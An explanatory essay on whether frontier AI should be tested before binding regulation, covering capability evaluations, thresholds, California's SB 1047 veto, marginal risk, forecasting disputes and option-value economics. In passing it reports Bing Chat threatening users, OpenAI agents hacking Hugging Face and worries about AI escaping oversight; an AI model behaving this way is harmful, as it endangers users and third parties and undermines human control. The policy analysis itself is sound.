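# Should Frontier AI Be Evaluated Before It Is Bound by Regulation?

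## What does it mean to evaluate first and regulate later?

Under an evaluate-first policy, governments, companies or independent researchers measure the risks of the most capable AI models before legislators set binding rules for them. Supporters expect better evidence to produce better rules. Critics reply that this order delays protection and leaves much of the evidence with the companies being evaluated. The dispute is hard to follow unless the terms are defined, because "evaluation" and "regulation" can each mean several things, and people use the phrase "evaluate first" for quite different plans.

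### Frontier models

A general-purpose AI model can carry out many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer. Developers train the model on very large amounts of data, and these abilities emerge from the patterns it learns rather than from line-by-line programming. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so which models qualify changes as newer ones overtake older ones.

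Few organisations can build a frontier AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do once trained. This unpredictability is the basic reason for testing. Systems in older safety-critical industries must often meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance for AI.

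A law needs a more precise criterion than "most capable". Many proposals use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, which a developer can count before anyone tests the model. It is a rough measure, and it leaves out the extra computing power that developers can now use to improve a model's performance while it works on an answer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that compute and cost can be poor proxies for danger, but argues that nothing better may be available until government agencies can evaluate models well themselves. Even the choice of which companies a rule covers therefore depends partly on how well models can be tested.

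### What testers do

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the term in a similar way. In this debate, the tests mainly cover abilities that could cause serious harm. A model's propensity, meaning how it tends to behave in ordinary use, is a separate matter. An evaluation usually has four steps.

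Testers start by choosing a threat. They use threat modelling, a structured way of mapping how a harm could come about, to turn a general worry into something they can test, such as a novice seeking help to make a pathogen or a gang trying to get into a company's network. Most developers' safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to Bengio and colleagues. A threat that nobody picks at this stage goes untested, however good the rest of the work is.

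Evaluators next need tasks that stand in for the threat. A task can be closed-ended, with a fixed set of answers, or open-ended, where the model has to produce something new. It can also run over many steps that involve planning, tool use and correction. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut. Longer tasks are closer to real activity. Some abilities cannot be tested directly. A faithful test of weapons development, for example, would involve doing some of it. Besides fixed tests, developers use red teams, groups of people who play the attacker and adapt their probing to the model.

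The third step, elicitation, means drawing out the model's best performance. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions and the wrong tools. Testers therefore vary the prompts, add supporting software and allow more computing power per answer, aiming to match the effort of a determined attacker. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer concedes that outsiders may work significantly harder at elicitation than its own testers, and therefore calls for conservative evaluations. The assessors still gave the framework only 50% on this criterion, because the company had not justified its claim that its methods were comprehensive enough.

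Finally, testers compare the result with a threshold, a limit in numbers or words that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers a particular response. When a company fixes that response in advance, it has made an if-then commitment. OpenAI and Meta each set their own thresholds. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development at the "Critical" tier until specified safeguards were in place, while Meta's ruled out release at "High" and required development to stop at "Critical". Some developers also set a lower alert threshold, so that they get a warning before a model can reach the dangerous level between two rounds of testing.

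The comparison can be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### From capability to risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A capability evaluation gives neither on its own. A full risk assessment also has to estimate how likely anyone is to attempt the harm, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how much the safeguards would stop.

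Two models with identical test scores can pose different risks. A developer that offers its model only through an online service can filter requests, vet users and close accounts. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Risk also depends on what people could already do with existing tools. Analysts call the risk a model adds beyond that baseline marginal risk. A model may score well on a test of dangerous knowledge but add little risk if it gives a would-be attacker nothing beyond what a search engine turns up.

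Risk management standards typically have four components: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. Capability tests help with identification and analysis. They reveal little about governance, such as whether a company's staff will act on a bad result, and they don't measure what happens once millions of people use the model. To learn that, assessors need audits, field tests and incident reports.

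### A cyber example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help criminals break into company networks. Testers build simulated systems with hidden weaknesses and grade the tasks by the expertise each one needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, uses a scale of this kind. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes the scale as running from technical non-experts through experienced practitioners to nation-state actors. The testers give the model a command line, let it write and run code, and allow it many attempts. The model solves eight of ten practitioner tasks and none of the nation-state tasks. The developer had set its threshold at practitioner level, so the model has crossed it.

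Such an evaluation shows that the model, with good tools and in a simulation, can do much of what a trained professional can do, but not whether break-ins will rise. *Asymmetry by Design*, a paper on giving cyber defenders an advantage in access to AI, lists what else an assessor would need to know: how easy and cheap it is for attackers to adopt the model, how their resources compare with those of defenders, and how large the harm could be. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair the same weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they are still uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

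Because a complete threat model is hard to build, *Asymmetry by Design* recommends that developers use the capability level as a stand-in for real-world risk. That is reasonable when a company is deciding who gets early access, because it can revise the decision next month. The same shortcut is much harder to justify as the basis for a permanent legal prohibition.

Suppose a government official now receives the result. She could leave the release to the company. If the law gives her the power, she could instead require the company to report the result and watch for misuse, restrict access to vetted defenders for some months, or forbid release. To choose, she needs the missing facts about attackers and defenders as well as the result of eight out of ten, and she needs a view on how much risk the public should bear. At present, developers largely make that last judgement themselves, and Bengio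 and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking it before release.

### Binding rules, process and substance

Binding regulation means rules that developers must follow by law, with penalties for breaking them. Many existing arrangements are not binding. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, for example, 16 developers voluntarily committed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models.

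Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of binding regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules limit how they do it. Their example is food regulation, where a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

A labelling rule lets the maker of a very sugary cereal keep selling it, but requires the maker to measure the sugar and print the figure. To write that rule, a regulator needs an agreed way to measure sugar, but doesn't need proof that the cereal makes people ill. To ban an ingredient, the regulator needs evidence of harm, some idea of the dose that causes it, and a judgement about what manufacturers will use instead. Labelling also produces data that researchers can use if someone later proposes a ban.

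For AI, process rules include duties to register a frontier model with the government, assess its risks, let an independent party assess them too, and report serious incidents. A rule that forbids the release of any model above a certain level of cyber capability is substantive. Casper and colleagues set out 15 objectives for evidence-seeking policy, nine of which only require documentation. They argue that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Other researchers and companies dispute this view.

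The line between process rules and substantive rules is less clear than the food example suggests. A requirement to test a model is a process rule, but a law that also bars the sale of models that fail contains a substantive rule. Process rules can also be burdensome. Casper and colleagues count risk assessments among the more burdensome items on their list, though they note that the largest developers have publicly committed to doing them.

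### The evidence dilemma

The question of whether to evaluate or regulate first reflects what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain capability quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. Their report makes no policy recommendations and presents the dilemma without favouring either side, so both sides can cite it.

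Two problems complicate the choice between regulating now and regulating later. First, the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so a legislature that starts today is writing rules for models it has not seen. Second, waiting does not by itself produce evidence. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. A government that cannot obtain this information may know little more after waiting than it did before.

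### Four possible orders

Evaluation and law can follow one another in at least four ways.

| Order | Legal duty at the start | What later results do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing, then law | None; developers decide whether to admit testers | Help legislators decide whether to write rules at all |
| Duty to be tested, then substantive rules | Developers must submit models for testing and share the results | Help legislators set limits on what developers may release |
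| Law with triggers | Legislators enact the restrictions, which lie dormant | Bring a restriction into force once a model crosses a fixed level |
| Law first, standards to follow | Developers must meet broad duties, such as managing serious risks | Help experts write the technical detail of compliance |

If testing is voluntary, officials learn of the imagined cyber model's practitioner-level result only if the developer lets them test the model or chooses to tell them, and the developer may still release it immediately. Mandatory testing guarantees that officials see the result, but they cannot act on it until the legislature passes another law, unless existing powers cover the case.

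Under a law with triggers, a finding of practitioner-level capability would restrict a model to vetted users without a new vote, if the legislature had already written that rule. This moves the if-then commitment from company policy into statute. It saves time at the moment of danger, but it requires agreement beforehand on the test, the level and who runs the evaluation, and it depends heavily on tests whose reliability is in doubt. Where broad law comes first, the developer already has a duty to keep serious cyber risk under control when the result arrives, though nobody may yet know whether its particular safeguards satisfy that duty. The European Union has roughly followed this second path, with an AI Act that entered into force in 2024 and a code of practice, published in 2025, that helps companies comply with it.

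"Evaluation before regulation" can describe more than one row of the table, depending on which rules the speaker means. If "regulation" means any new legal duty on developers, the phrase describes voluntary testing followed, perhaps, by law. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, comes close to this reading when he argues, in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, for leaving the existing regulatory regime only once the marginal risks of AI are understood. If "regulation" means substantive limits, a person can favour evaluating first and still want a mandatory testing law this year. Casper and colleagues criticise calls for "evidence-based" policy, but they propose process rules now and allow substantive rules to wait, which is evaluating first in this narrower sense. A law with triggers also fits the phrase in a way, because legislators pass it early but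 its restrictions apply only after a test result triggers them.

The phrase also leaves open who gets to see the evaluation. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but was not releasing it publicly. A government can thus put evaluation first while outside researchers cannot check what it measures or what thresholds it sets.

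## What are the arguments for and against waiting for measurements?

People who want measurements first argue that early rules may aim at the wrong risk, single out models by a poor proxy such as training compute, burden useful work, and prove hard to repeal once the mistake is clear. Opponents of a California bill made versions of these arguments in 2024, and much of the later debate still refers to that bill.

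### The veto of SB 1047

The bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 calculations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to switch such a model off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Both chambers of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

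In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also argued that the bill covered too much, because it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted the law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

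Only part of this supports waiting. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the bill was too narrow, which is a reason to widen it rather than wait. Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks. He felt he lacked a measured basis for deciding which models deserved the strictest duties, but he did not say what finding would have been enough. In a statement quoted by Legal Dive, the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

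### A high standard for "highly committal" policy

Five days before the veto, 17 academics had published a more general version of the argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risks. As an example, they cited the compute thresholds in a US executive order and the EU's AI Act, and saw "no solid evidence behind these numbers".

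Much depends on what counts as "highly committal", which the article does not define. A ban on releasing certain models plainly qualifies, but a duty to register a model may not. The academics seem to have meant more restrictive rules, because they favoured transparency requirements, suggested a registry of capable models and wanted a system for reporting harms after release. They also expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future. A legislator could therefore accept the article's argument and still vote for a reporting law.

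She would find it harder to tell when the evidence was good enough for anything stronger. The article ends with four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each one, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues called these "unworkably vague". They also pointed out that a public database of AI risks, with a taxonomy, already existed when the article came out, so the first milestone had arguably been met before the work began.

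### Costs that are hard to undo

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that regulation creates categories and can freeze them too soon. A law that labels insurance or hiring "high-risk" covers programs that only read scanned forms as well as programs that decide who gets a policy. People will also invent tasks that lawmakers did not foresee and that do not fit the law's categories. Narayanan and Kapoor add that limiting who may build or distribute powerful models would concentrate the market, and that if many products then relied on the same few models, they would share the same flaws.

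The claim about repeal has weaker support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by the same two authors, describes how the US government once tried to restrict encryption software through export controls, proposed back doors and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled this back, and encryption became the foundation of online banking. The episode is good evidence that a government can badly misjudge a new technology, but because the policy was reversed, it does little to show that such mistakes last. A better example of permanence is the FBI's surveillance apparatus, whose expansion the two authors trace to the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite.

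### How much risk does AI add?

Newsom and the 17 academics worried about whether rules would fit the risks, but Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, doubts that most of the risks are new. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that decades of law already govern computer systems, and that legislators should go beyond it only once they understand the marginal risk of AI. As evidence, he says that many people called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models were then in public use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". He adds that others warned that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen a single meaningful example.

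Marginal risk is a sound guide to where effort should go, but the term has two meanings in this debate. Bommasani and colleagues count any additional risk compared with existing technologies, while Casado means "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental shift in policy. Suppose a model cuts the cost of an ordinary ransomware attack by nine-tenths. The marginal risk would be large under the broader definition but might be zero under Casado's, because ransomware is an old problem. A legislator who followed Casado would therefore have to wait for an unprecedented kind of risk. Wiener used the broader definition to defend his bill. He told KQED that people were already trying to do the things the bill addressed, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier to shut down a power grid or build a chemical weapon.

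People misjudged particular models when they raised the failed alarms, but those mistakes are little evidence about a later model with different abilities. Casado's remark that discussion of marginal risk was mostly about "hypotheticals" is also out of date, at least for cyberattacks. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. Earlier that year, the developer Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities.

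In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026), Dean Ball takes the Mythos model as a sign that laissez-faire is "unlikely to work", although he helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and thinks a light touch should be the starting point. He did not find the model especially surprising, since people had discussed and forecast such hacking abilities for years. He accepts that the danger is real but opposes licensing, because he thinks no single body could cover such a broad range of risks or withstand the political pressure.

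### Forecasts that nobody can check

The gravest risks have no past harm to count, so some advocates of early action cite probabilities instead. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these numbers are too weak to justify restrictions. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike from physics and records of smaller impacts. Human extinction through AI has no comparable past cases or theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement.

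Judgements of AI risk differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why track records don't show which forecasters to trust. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, and so exaggerates every rarer danger. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If ε is G's minimum forecast, here 0.01, G is wrong only on the fraction ε of events with probabilities below ε, and only slightly wrong on those. F's average advantage is therefore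 about ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, two standard ways of scoring forecasts. Chance moves the average score over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N). Distinguishing F's advantage from chance therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic rule, and about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier rule.

Those figures would be smaller if F and G answered the same questions, because much of the luck would cancel out. A similar calculation then gives something like a hundred thousand forecasts for the logarithmic rule. Nobody will make that many checkable forecasts about rare catastrophes either, so the conclusion still holds.

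This is an odd argument for waiting, though, because if a risk has no precedent and no theory behind it, another year of capability tests will not supply them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the situation to change soon. They tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would increase the danger, and to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. A reader commented under their essay that anyone who cannot estimate the danger can hardly be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

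Their defence rests on the burden of proof. A liberal state, they say, should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. The precautionary principle puts the burden on those promoting the technology. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by US states, describes it as requiring them to provide evidence of benefits that would justify the technology's spread. More testing can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what to do when test results are missing or unclear.

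### Who produces the evidence?

The case for waiting also rests on the assumption that evidence will build up fairly with time, which Casper and colleagues reject. One reason is that developers disclose selectively. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, the search assistant sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but published no report on their causes, so outside researchers could not learn from the episode.

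Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can spot a model making openly hostile remarks about a group of people, and developers can train it to stop, but subtler prejudice in its word associations survives the training. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests meant to assess harmlessness mainly tracked a model's general capability. Industry money may also bias the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most academic computer scientists have at some point taken funding from large technology companies or worked for them.

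A long run without accidents can be mistaken for proof of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 after nine successful launches. But they also say that engineers had safety warnings and neglected them, so the example shows the danger of ignoring evidence more than the danger of lacking it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, instead uses Mount St. Helens, where geologists expected an eruption although the volcano had been quiet for over a century. However, geologists understood volcanoes far better than anyone understands how a future AI system might escape control, a gap that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about.

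Bias can also run in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, and that many AI researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world. Both tendencies would push estimates of catastrophe upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor are criticizing forecasts, while Casper and colleagues mostly discuss published research and company disclosures, so both could be right.

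Waiting may make the evidence worse. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, because their behaviour is getting harder to explain. Her organisation supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, so it is not neutral on the question. If she is right, a government that postpones access to models loses information it can't easily recover.

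### The charge of delay

Casper and colleagues also accuse companies and their allies of often demanding more evidence in order to delay regulation. They see a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain and climate change. They print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess the sources, which are a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. They also report that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The article's authors added a note in October 2024 saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not specify which.

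Readers deserved to know about those ties, which are a reason to check the argument more carefully but do not refute it. The quotations are weaker evidence than they seem, because people say the science is too uncertain whether or not it is. Not all critics of early rules conceal their interests. According to Fortune (2024), Casado said that as a venture capitalist he "clearly" had a bias and should not be driving the conversation. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating the people who call for evidence as a single group.

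The evidence better supports a milder worry, that interested parties have too much say in what officials hear. *Regulating AI* found that industry voices had disproportionate influence on the committees it studied, and that those committees barely considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines public comments to US federal agencies, distinguishes "issue advocates", who bring evidence that narrows the choice to the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who bring evidence that widens the choice.

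Because motives are hard to prove, it is easier to ask people which finding would change their mind. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, proposed such a test in 2024 when it urged people who were serious about evidence to name concrete triggers for action. Neither Newsom's message nor Casado's essay names one. The academics' proposed blueprint would have named triggers, but they did not write it.

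### Fifteen ways to get better evidence

Casper and colleagues would let governments wait for evidence before imposing bans, but not before requiring documentation, because documentation gives governments information they lack. They set out 15 objectives for putting this into practice, and in February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions' progress on them.

| Objectives | What they involve | Position in February 2025 |
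|---|---|---|
| Institutions (1) | A public institute researches risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice | Canada, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US had one; Brazil and China had gone part of the way |
| Documentation (9) | Developers register models, describe them, assess their risks, have an independent party do so too, plan mitigations, monitor use, and record security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures | The EU met six in full and three in part; the UK met none; the US had partial proposals on two |
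| Accountability (2) | Authorities receive full documents and the public a redacted version; courts can compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers | Nobody met either in full |
| Labels, whistleblowers and incidents (3) | Developers label AI-generated content, refrain from punishing staff who report violations, and report serious incidents | China and the EU met two each and Brazil one; the others met none in full |

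The EU fully met nine of the 15. Brazil, China and South Korea met three each, and Canada, the UK and the US met one each. The scores are based on the rules as written. Many of the EU's duties did not yet apply, and Brazil's score depends on a bill that had passed the Senate but not the lower house. The table is also somewhat dated, particularly for the US, where several states have since passed their own laws.

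The accountability objectives give the documents their force. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down hazards, because an opposing attorney can use an engineer's worried email in court. A company that follows this advice has less evidence about its own product. Casper and colleagues would require the record and then let courts compare it with rival developers' records, so that a company that documented little would look careless. They expect developers to start competing on the quality of their risk management.

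Such rules would correct some of the biases better than others. Mandatory reports make selective disclosure harder, and independent assessment reduces the reliance on industry-funded research. But a developer that has to assess its risks will run the tests that exist, so harms that are hard to measure will remain hard to detect. A reporting duty also can't provide past examples of a kind of accident that has never happened. The Center for AI Policy argues that even if current evaluations were "no better than junk", governments should still require analysis and reports as a basis for future rules. The center underrates the danger that a bad test in an official report can reassure people who would otherwise have stayed alert, which was Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

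### Are process rules really light?

Casper and colleagues answer the objection about burden by arguing that process rules are much less of a burden than bans. They also point to promises that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already made about the most demanding requirements. The answer is convincing for a duty to register, because a company wrongly included under a compute threshold only has to fill in some unnecessary forms. It also weakens the objection to compute as a proxy, because a crude threshold does much less damage when it is used to determine who files a report than when it is used to determine who may release a model.

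The answer is less convincing for the rest of the list. A company can revise a promise, choose its scope and break it without paying a fine, but it can do none of these with a statute. The commitments of the three largest developers are weak evidence of what a smaller firm just over the threshold could afford. Documentation is supposed to change behaviour because it can make a company lose a lawsuit. The proposal depends on that risk, which is a real cost, so calling the burden paperwork is misleading.

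The other common objection is regulatory creep, the fear that reporting duties will lead to tighter controls. Casper and colleagues concede that creep happens, but reply that reporting does not itself change the law. If process rules lead to stricter ones, they argue, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and a democratic society should not need protection from information about what it consumes. This is a good answer if officials respond proportionately to information. But they also argue at length that interested parties distort evidence before it reaches officials, and distorted evidence can produce too much regulation as well as too little.

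Jonathan Tam's *United States* (2026), a lawyer's survey of the new state laws, describes duties that have since grown heavier. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These are still process rules. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026, would move closer to substantive regulation. According to WLRN, it would combine audits with a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill gives some support to the prediction that audits would arrive with stronger powers attached, although it had not become law by late November. WLRN links the series of federal proposals to the Hugging Face hack, so that incident may have contributed more to them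 than any reporting rule did.

### Where the two sides have moved closer

Bommasani returned to the subject in July 2025 with an article in *Science*, written with 19 other scholars. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he said the aim was to show how policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that governments avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He also acknowledged that people had used the demand for evidence to obstruct governance. The 2024 article mostly called for research to inform policy, while the new one called on policymakers to make that research possible by requiring companies to disclose more about how they manage risk, encouraging them to let outsiders test models before release, and protecting independent researchers who test in good faith.

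That is close to what Casper and colleagues want, and Narayanan, a co-author of both articles, has moved toward the same position in his work with Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends "evidence-seeking policies", including transparency requirements, adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection, as useful whichever view of AI proves correct. In their 2026 essay, he and Kapoor list transparency, auditing and safe harbours for safety research as common ground with people who fear AI much more than they do, and complain that the federal government has yet to act on any of these.

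One remaining difference is that Casper and colleagues would require developers to have an independent party assess their models, whereas the *Science* article recommends incentives. This matters most for companies with something to hide, because they are the most likely to turn down an incentive.

A larger difference is about where to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems. They note that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restricting release can't gain much time. They grant that this time has some value, since well-run evaluations before release could give defenders a head start, and they place voluntary evaluations low on their scale of extraordinary interventions. They place licensing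 much higher, and expect it to follow if advocates of restrictions never say where they would stop.

### The case against any new rule

Some writers reject even the common ground. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticises a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deployment. The article argues that the department could end up nationalising the technology, and that few people will develop more advanced models if they might lose their company by succeeding. Its account of the bill is imprecise, but its fear that information leads to control is the strongest form of the creep objection.

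Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues that Congress should let laboratories deploy models and learn from errors that are "small and diverse". He would stop states from enforcing laws that treat the smallest possibility of existential disaster as a reason for extreme precaution, though he also wants developers to share information. Learning from errors is a sensible way to improve most products, but it depends on the errors staying small, and his opponents think the first serious one may not. Stout (2026), replying to Ball in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues more narrowly, and more defensibly, that a rule should act on the place where a risk arises and that a general law about "AI" may miss it.

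Supporters of a hands-off policy also have to explain where the missing measurements will come from. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Bailey (2026) writes that American officials cannot yet measure the risks of frontier models dependably, have not settled how to respond to them and lack a body designed for either job. A government in that position can wait for years without learning much about the risks.

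In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock take a position between the camps. They warn that experts often fail to recognise exponential growth in time, citing the International Energy Agency's repeated predictions that solar power would level off while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. They want governments to build the capacity to act before deciding how to use it. Their proposals include secure channels for whistleblowers, testing of models before release, and legal definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Updatable definitions would address two of the objections to early rules, since a regulator could replace a bad proxy without waiting for the legislature to repeal it. But they would also give the regulator more discretion, which Reason and Frazier distrust.

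American politicians have not moved towards agreement as the academics have. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that legislation couldn't be rushed. The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. After the election Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), saw signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might attract majorities large enough to override a presidential veto. He thought it would be much harder to win such majorities for a strong standalone AI law.

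## How long is waiting for better evidence worth its cost?

Waiting for a measurement is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision and the benefit of a better decision would outweigh the harm that builds up in the meantime. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about forests, factories and pollution. Both sides of the AI dispute can draw on their results.

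### What it is worth to know

Suppose a government can build a road through a forest now or decide in ten years. The road is worth 60. Future generations will value the forest at either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and the government can find out which only by waiting. The forest is worth 50 on average, so a planner who goes by averages builds the road now. If she waits instead, she builds it only if the forest turns out to be worthless, so she ends up with either 60 or 100, which averages 80. The extra 20 is the value of information, the average gain from learning something before deciding. Waiting makes sense as long as the loss from ten years without the road is less than 20.

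Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let B(1, θ) be the later benefit of developing the land and B(0, θ) the later benefit of preserving it, where θ stands for whatever is still unknown. The value of keeping the choice open is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where E means the average over everything θ might be. In the first term the planner learns θ and then picks the better use. In the second she picks whichever use is better on average. The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns, and it is zero if no possible finding would change her choice.

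Economists call this difference option value, since an uncut forest preserves the option to build later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs generally justifies some restriction of it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He found that planners who replace unknown values with averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone building a factory may do well to wait for "better (but never complete) information", even if the factory already looks profitable. Fisher shows that the environmental and business versions are mathematically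 equivalent.

Both versions depend on learning something during the delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, so a test that reveals little gives little reason to wait.

### Which step is irreversible?

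In the forest example, building is the irreversible step. For AI, the closest equivalent is publishing a model's weights, and if that is the step that matters, Arrow and Fisher's argument supports restricting release until more is known. People who want to evaluate first usually see passing the law as the irreversible step. Companies spend money to comply, and the legislature may never find time to repeal it. On that view, the same argument supports postponing the law.

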